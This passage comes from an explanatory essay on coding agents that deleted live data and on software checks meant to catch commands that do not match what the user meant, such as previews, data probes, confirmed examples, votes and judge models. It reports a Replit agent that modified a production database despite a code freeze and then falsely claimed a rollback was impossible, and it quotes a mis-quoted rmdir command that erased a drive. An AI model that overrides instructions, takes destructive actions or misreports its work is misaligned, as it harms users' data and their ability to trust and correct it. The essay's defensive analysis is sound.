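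The agent could have looked up which service and environment used the volume before deleting it. Railway has instead made deletions through this interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). This makes a wrong deletion much less harmful, but it doesn't check whether the user wanted the deletion.

### Damage without a false belief about the system

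In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent changed his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, which meant it was not to change anything. Anyone could tell the command was wrong without understanding what it meant, because the freeze ruled out every change, and read-only access to the database would have enforced the freeze.

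After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. ITPro reported that he tried a rollback and it worked. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion. A person who accepts such a report may give up on data that still exists.

An agent can also have the right picture of the files and write a command that does something else. In June 2026, a Cursor user asked the agent to move a project folder to another drive. The move succeeded, and the agent then tried to remove the empty folder it had left on the desktop. The user's bug report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, reproduces the command. Shortened, it was:

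```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\...\""
```

`rmdir /s /q` deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. The agent had put one pair of quotation marks inside another, and Windows applied the command to the whole drive. The paths in the output began with a single backslash, which stands for the top of the current drive, so the shell probably treated the backslash before the inner quotation mark as the folder to delete.

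The user lost about 200 gigabytes and had to reinstall Windows. A Cursor employee replied that the report matched a known problem with nested quotation marks. The `rmdir` command ran without approval because automatic execution was on, although one step earlier Cursor had recorded the user's approval before deleting a file with its own tool. In the formula, *ŝ* equaled *s*, but *c* was wrong. Before running the command, a program could have worked out its real target and compared it with the desktop folder named in the agent's description.

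The Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost months of editing in October 2026, weeks before its release. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing its sources, that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the finished season. TV4, which had commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Both accounts could be right if a person gave an agent access that it shouldn't have had. The backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again. Without knowing the command or the agent's task, we can't tell what check would have helped.

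### Separating the causes

The table shows which causes each account supports. "Wide access" means that the agent could reach something its task didn't require.

| Case | False belief about the system | Disregarded instruction | Wide access | Backup missing, lost or hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | No | Apparently |
| Windows junctions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shadow database | Yes | None reported | Yes | Partly |
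| DataTalks.Club | Yes | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| PocketOS | Yes, by the agent's account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replit | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deleted C: drive | No, the command was wrong | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Swedish television | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly | Yes |

The first four cases are the clearest examples of a missing check of meaning. In each, the agent was working on something the user had asked for, and one fact about the system would have shown that the command was wrong. The deleted drive is nearly as clear an example, but the missing fact was how Windows would interpret the command.

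Wide access lets a wrong command do more damage, and missing backups make the damage last longer, but neither deletes anything by itself. They are also easier to fix, since a developer can remove an agent's access to the live database without predicting which mistakes it will make. Narrower access would probably have prevented at least the shadow database, PocketOS and Replit losses. It is therefore an exaggeration to treat all eight cases as evidence that software needs to check what a command means.

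### What incident reports can and cannot show

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a valid command can pass every check on its form and destroy live data. Eight cases don't show how often this happens. If *R* losses become public, *q* is the share of losses that people report, and *N* is the number of commands that agents run, the rate of damage per command is

$$\frac{R}{qN}$$

Only *R* is known even roughly. Twenty public losses in a year, for example, would be compatible with very different loss rates. If people report one loss in 100 and agents run ten billion commands, one command in five million causes a loss. If people report one loss in 1,000 and agents run 100 million commands, one command in 5,000 does.

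The chance that someone reports an incident, *q*, is probably small and depends on how dramatic the loss is. In the discussion of the Gemini case, one programmer mentions asking Claude to remove a single function, and it deleted the whole file. Others describe similar deletions, which they could often undo with Git. People rarely write long posts about files they quickly restored. They are even less likely to report commands that a system correctly refused, so these cases can't show how well existing checks work either.

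Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they record failures but not the commands that worked. Their accounts of the failures can also be unreliable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines Gupta's lost files with a separate security flaw that let attackers steal data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, though Railway later recovered the data. The AI Incident Database includes Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which gives the date of the deletion as Friday, 25 April, although 25 April was a Saturday.

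The cases don't show which model is safest. Claude appears in half of the table's rows, but that could be because many programmers use it. The cases also don't show that agents are more dangerous than people. People make similar mistakes. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, deleted a directory on the wrong database server, and the company lost about six hours of data. Abdelwahab argues that agents work faster than people and have a poorer sense of what a command will affect. That is plausible, but testing it would require giving people and agents the same tasks and counting their errors.

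Measuring how often such damage occurs requires a record of every run, as Matter kept for agents that invented missing packages. The companies that make coding agents could do this on a much larger scale if their records were complete, but Cursor's may not be. According to the report on the deleted drive, Cursor's list of files deleted by AI includes only those removed with its own deletion tool inside Git projects, and it omits the 200 gigabytes erased by the command.

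## Checks that test meaning

To catch a wrong deletion, software needs to compare the command with something that represents part of what the user meant, such as a rule, the data, a confirmed example or another model's interpretation of the request.

| Check | Compares the output with | Mainly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written in advance | Conditions that hold for every request | Wrong outputs that obey the rules |
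| Preview of the effect | What a person expects to happen | Wrong effects of the expected size |
| Data probe | Values stored in the database | Misread questions |
| Confirmed example | The user's answer about one case | Cases nobody asked about |
| Vote among samples | Other outputs for the same request | Mistakes that most samples share |
| Model as judge | A model's reading of the request | Mistakes the judge would also make |
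| Formal verification | A specification | Errors in the specification |

### Rules written in advance

The simplest rules, such as the shop's €500 limit, apply to a single value. A cross-field rule compares values within a record, for example to check that a refund doesn't come before the purchase. An invariant is a condition that must hold before and after every change. For example, requiring that an order's refunds never total more than the customer paid prevents the program from paying a full refund twice, an error that checking each record on its own would miss.

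Such rules take almost no computing time, and they raise no false alarms if they hold for every request. Most of the effort goes into thinking of them. Like refinement types, they still accept a refund of €4 when it should be €40.

Models can write rules too. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes a test in which models wrote conditions that functions' results should meet, using only descriptions of the functions. The conditions caught about one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects.

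The system in *PV-SQL* takes its rules from the wording of each question. The query must remove duplicates if the question contains "unique", and must use `SUM` if it contains "total". The model must repair any query that breaks a rule. With GPT-4o, the full system answered 65.1% of BIRD's questions correctly, compared with 61.8% without this step. False alarms should be rare, since 99.4% of BIRD's reference queries satisfied the rules, although many of those queries are wrong.

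But the rules test only whether a query contains a certain construct. The shop's query that returned €250 instead of €150 contains `SUM`, and the one that left out a tied product contains `LIMIT 1`, so both would pass. Even when the researchers derived the rules from the reference answers, the system fixed only 15.7% of its remaining failures.

### Previews and simulated calls

A dry run works out what a command would do without doing it, as Terraform's plan does. Before deleting rows from a database, a program can count the rows that match the deletion's condition. It can also run the deletion inside a transaction (a group of changes that the database can still cancel), count the deleted rows, and then cancel the transaction. This is slower and can block other users, but the count can include rows in linked tables, such as orders that would be deleted along with an account. Cancelling the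 transaction doesn't take back an email that the deletion triggered.

Many tools have no dry run. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates the tools instead. It first checks a call against the tool's schema, and a helper model then checks whether each argument makes sense. If a share-price tool needs the symbol AAPL, "Apple Inc." has the right type but is wrong. If the call passes, a model writes a plausible tool response and updates a description of the resulting state. A judge model then compares that state with the user's request, and the model that made the call tries again if something is missing.

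In a test of the argument checks, Gecko accepted every correct call and caught every format error, but it caught only 63% to 71% of the errors in meaning, depending on the helper model. The helper is instructed to treat an argument as valid when uncertain. This instruction probably helps explain both results, since it avoids false alarms but lets through plausible wrong values, such as the shop's C-10428.

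The judge model rejected 87.5% of failed attempts. It also rejected 3.3% of successful attempts when the tools were real and 8.7% when they were simulated.

On tasks with several rounds, Gecko raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61% to 72%. The rate was 70.5% without the argument checks and 61.5% without the judge, so most of the gain depended on the judge's comparison of the outcome with the request. The newer GPT-5.5 gained less on a set of customer-service tasks, rising from 85.5% to 87.9%.

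If a simulated tool looks up data that Gecko doesn't have, its instructions require it to invent realistic data instead of returning a "not found" message. A search for the factory's nonexistent station BOND-1 would therefore return convincing measurements. A simulated deletion also can't show how many real accounts would be deleted. For the customer-service tasks, Zhang and colleagues let the model use the real tools for reading data and simulated only the tools that change it. That seems the better design wherever reading is safe.

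### Probing the data

PV-SQL also runs small queries before it writes the main one. In one example, about late shipments to customers in California, the first small query shows that the database stores the state as `CA`, and the second finds a shipping date and a required date that the main query can compare. The system ran an average of 2.65 small queries per question. Without them, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 62.1%.

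The full system had 42% fewer failures from misreading the database than GPT-4o alone, but only 6% fewer from misreading the question. (A model classified the failures, and the researchers found it was right in 88 of the 100 cases they checked.) This makes sense, because the data can show how the shop stores dates but not whether the manager meant the order date or the refund date.

### Examples that the user confirms

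A user can often judge a concrete case more easily than code. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could return 1, 2, 3, 4 by keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4 by removing every number that repeats. A user who sees both results knows which one she wants.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder, a system that looks for such cases. A model writes several programs and several tests, and the software runs every test on every program. It then asks the user about the test *t* with the highest score

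$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}$$

where *G*⁺ is the set of programs that pass the test and *G*⁻ the set that fail it. If eight programs split four to four, the score is 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. If all eight behave the same way, the score is 0, so TiCoder can't expose a misreading that all the programs share.

Fifteen programmers, about half of them from universities, tried to find the correct program among five, with and without TiCoder. They succeeded 40% of the time without it and 84% when it first asked them whether the results of two tests were right. When they had to type the expected results themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

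Some of the typed answers were wrong. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, half of the participants typed 3 instead of 0. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program. The study was also small, and the researchers had chosen tests that were certain to eliminate at least one faulty program.

TiCoder, introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), needed the user to answer an average of only 1.7 questions on one problem set and 1.5 on another to find a test that matched the user's intent.

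### "Delete inactive accounts"

Suppose a manager at the shop types "delete inactive accounts". She means accounts with no orders or logins in the past two years. The shop has 20,000 customers, and 900 of their accounts fit this description. A model could easily read the request in three other ways.

| Reading of "inactive" | Accounts it would delete | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| No login for two years | 13,000 | Preview |
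| The `status` column contains "inactive" | 1,100 | Data probe |
| No order for two years | 1,300 | Confirmed example |

The preview shows the manager that the first command would delete 13,000 accounts. She expected about a thousand, so she stops it. The count is so high because most customers order through links in the shop's emails and never log in. A count of 1,100 or 1,300 would not have surprised her.

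For the second reading, a data probe lists a few of the accounts with their latest orders. Several of these customers ordered last week. They were listed because the shop uses the `status` column to record who has cancelled the newsletter. A rule against deleting any account with an order in the past month would also have blocked this command, if somebody had thought to write one.

A similar list for the third reading shows only old orders and looks fine. The software instead describes an account with an order three years ago and a login yesterday, and the manager answers that it should not be deleted. But a system like TiCoder finds this case only if some of the model's candidate commands check logins and others don't.

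### Why votes share mistakes

As with SQL queries, the software could also generate the command several times and use the most common reading. If three independent voters are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time:

$$3 \cdot 0.1^2 \cdot 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Voting among samples from one model filters out its occasional mistakes but makes its usual mistakes more likely to be chosen, because every sample comes from the same distribution. Suppose the model reads "inactive" as "no order for two years" 70% of the time and correctly 30% of the time. With five independent samples, the wrong reading wins the vote 84% of the time, and with more samples this approaches 100%.

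Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Comparing the answers of better models therefore exposes a smaller share of their mistakes, although they make fewer.

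The same happens with code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and then simulated votes among the resulting programs. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%.

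Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment with 27 programmers who separately wrote the same missile-defence program and whose programs often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote 48 working versions. Out of a million test inputs, 429 caused at least two versions to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. One task involved the smallest circle around three points, but many versions used the circle through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Another shared error came from an ambiguity in the specification.

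Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three versions. More than half of the original average came from a single version with 10,469 failures, which the other two versions in its group could usually outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three versions failed on each one.

### A second model as judge

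A judge model checks whether the output matches the request. This works for almost any output and needs no rules or specification. But a judge that misreads "inactive" the same way as the first model will approve the command. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. Gecko has the same risk, because in the main tests one model both planned the calls and judged the outcome.

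Adding judges helps less than one might expect. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth only

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 · 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

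All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, unanimous errors would almost never have occurred. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but a developer needs labelled examples to identify the best judge.

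Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but those people often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible. Other tasks give similar results, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't show which one.

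Developers may be able to choose models that fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how much smaller two models' answers become when a program compresses them together, which indicates how many patterns they share. The measure was adjusted for how often each character occurs. Among 38 models, the most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the least different pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers hardly mattered in the same kind of comparison. Even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict.

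A judge can also make results worse. When PV-SQL replaced its rules with a model that checked the queries, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 59.1%, below the 61.8% it reached with no check. Presumably the model flagged correct queries as wrong, and the repairs broke them.

### Proof against a specification

Formal verification covers every possible input, but it doesn't help if the specification is too weak, like the one for `Refund` in Dafny. Even experts can miss a weak specification. Lahiri describes a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. Its specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and prohibited repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

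Software can find such gaps by testing the specification. For the lists [1, 2] and [2, 3], the right result is [2]. The software replaces this with a wrong result, such as an empty list, and checks whether the specification accepts the wrong one. If so, the specification is too weak. The software also checks the right result, and a specification that rejects it is too strict.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) ran test cases on 527 specifications that GPT-5.3-Codex had written and that compiled, and found faults in 191. The same model, acting as judge, rejected 142 of the faulty specifications and 26 of the other 336. Using only the specifications the judge approved would reduce the faulty share from 36% to 14%.

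Writing a specification takes skill and time, so it is most worthwhile for software that many people use. Lahiri describes a system that turned the written standards for 20 network formats into specifications, then generated programs that provably read those formats correctly.

### False alarms, delay and approval without reading

Suppose the shop adds a judge with the error rates from *Verus-SpecGym*, and 2% of its 10,000 refunds are wrong.

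| Refunds | Judge raises an alarm | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong | 149 | 51 |
| 9,800 right | 758 | 9,042 |

Five out of six alarms are false. At the same costs as before, €5 per check and €40 per wrong refund, the shop spends €4,535 to save €5,960. If fewer than about 1.5% of the refunds were wrong, the judge would cost more than it saved. The judge therefore becomes less worthwhile as the model that writes the refunds improves.

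Tests written by models can also raise many false alarms. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), such tests caught 94% to 99.8% of wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. Most of the test suites were either good or very bad. Those that accepted one known correct solution rejected at most 5% of the other correct solutions, so a developer who has a working program can use it to filter out the bad suites.

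The delay varies widely, partly because the tasks differ. The table shows the average time per task, except in the first row.

| Check | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules enforced during generation (Chen and colleagues) | – | 1.1 to 1.5 times as long per token |
| Data probes and rules (*PV-SQL*) | 1.9 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Data probes and a model as verifier (*PV-SQL*) | 1.9 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
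| Simulated calls, up to three retries (Zhang and colleagues) | 7.5 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| Two tests confirmed by a person (Fakhoury and colleagues) | 328 seconds | 284 seconds |

The last row includes the time people spent reading code. They seem to have been slightly faster with the tests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A confirmation prompt catches errors only if somebody reads it. Lahiri describes developers who accept generated code with little or no review, and Alexey Grigorev let an agent apply a Terraform plan that he hadn't reviewed himself. An employee who sees five false alarms for every real one will probably start approving refunds without looking. If she reads half the alarms and approves the rest, she stops about 75 wrong refunds instead of 149.

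The wording of the confirmation prompt probably matters too. The manager has nothing to judge if the prompt is only "Run this command?", but she should stop when she reads "Delete 13,000 of 20,000 accounts?"

### Measures that only limit damage

Restricted permissions, staging copies, undo and backups make an error less costly. None of them tests whether a command does what the user asked.

To carry out the manager's request, the agent needs permission to delete accounts. The shop can still deny it access to the payment system, but permissions alone won't stop it from deleting the wrong accounts.

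A staging copy lets the shop try the deletion without touching live data. This trial checks the command's meaning only if somebody compares the result with what the manager wanted. Otherwise, a wrong command runs without error on the copy and then on the live database.

To make deletion reversible, the shop could hide the accounts immediately and erase them after 30 days, but somebody would have to notice the mistake in that time. The command that looked only at orders would delete 400 accounts by mistake. If each of those customers has a 1% chance of complaining within 30 days, the chance of at least one complaint is 98%. If only one account were deleted by mistake, it would be 1%. Undo therefore protects the shop much better against large mistakes than against small ones, and it can't recall money or emails already sent.

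Restoring last night's backup would bring back the 400 accounts but lose today's orders, unless somebody copies only the missing accounts from it. The shop also has to keep the backup where the agent has no permission to delete it.
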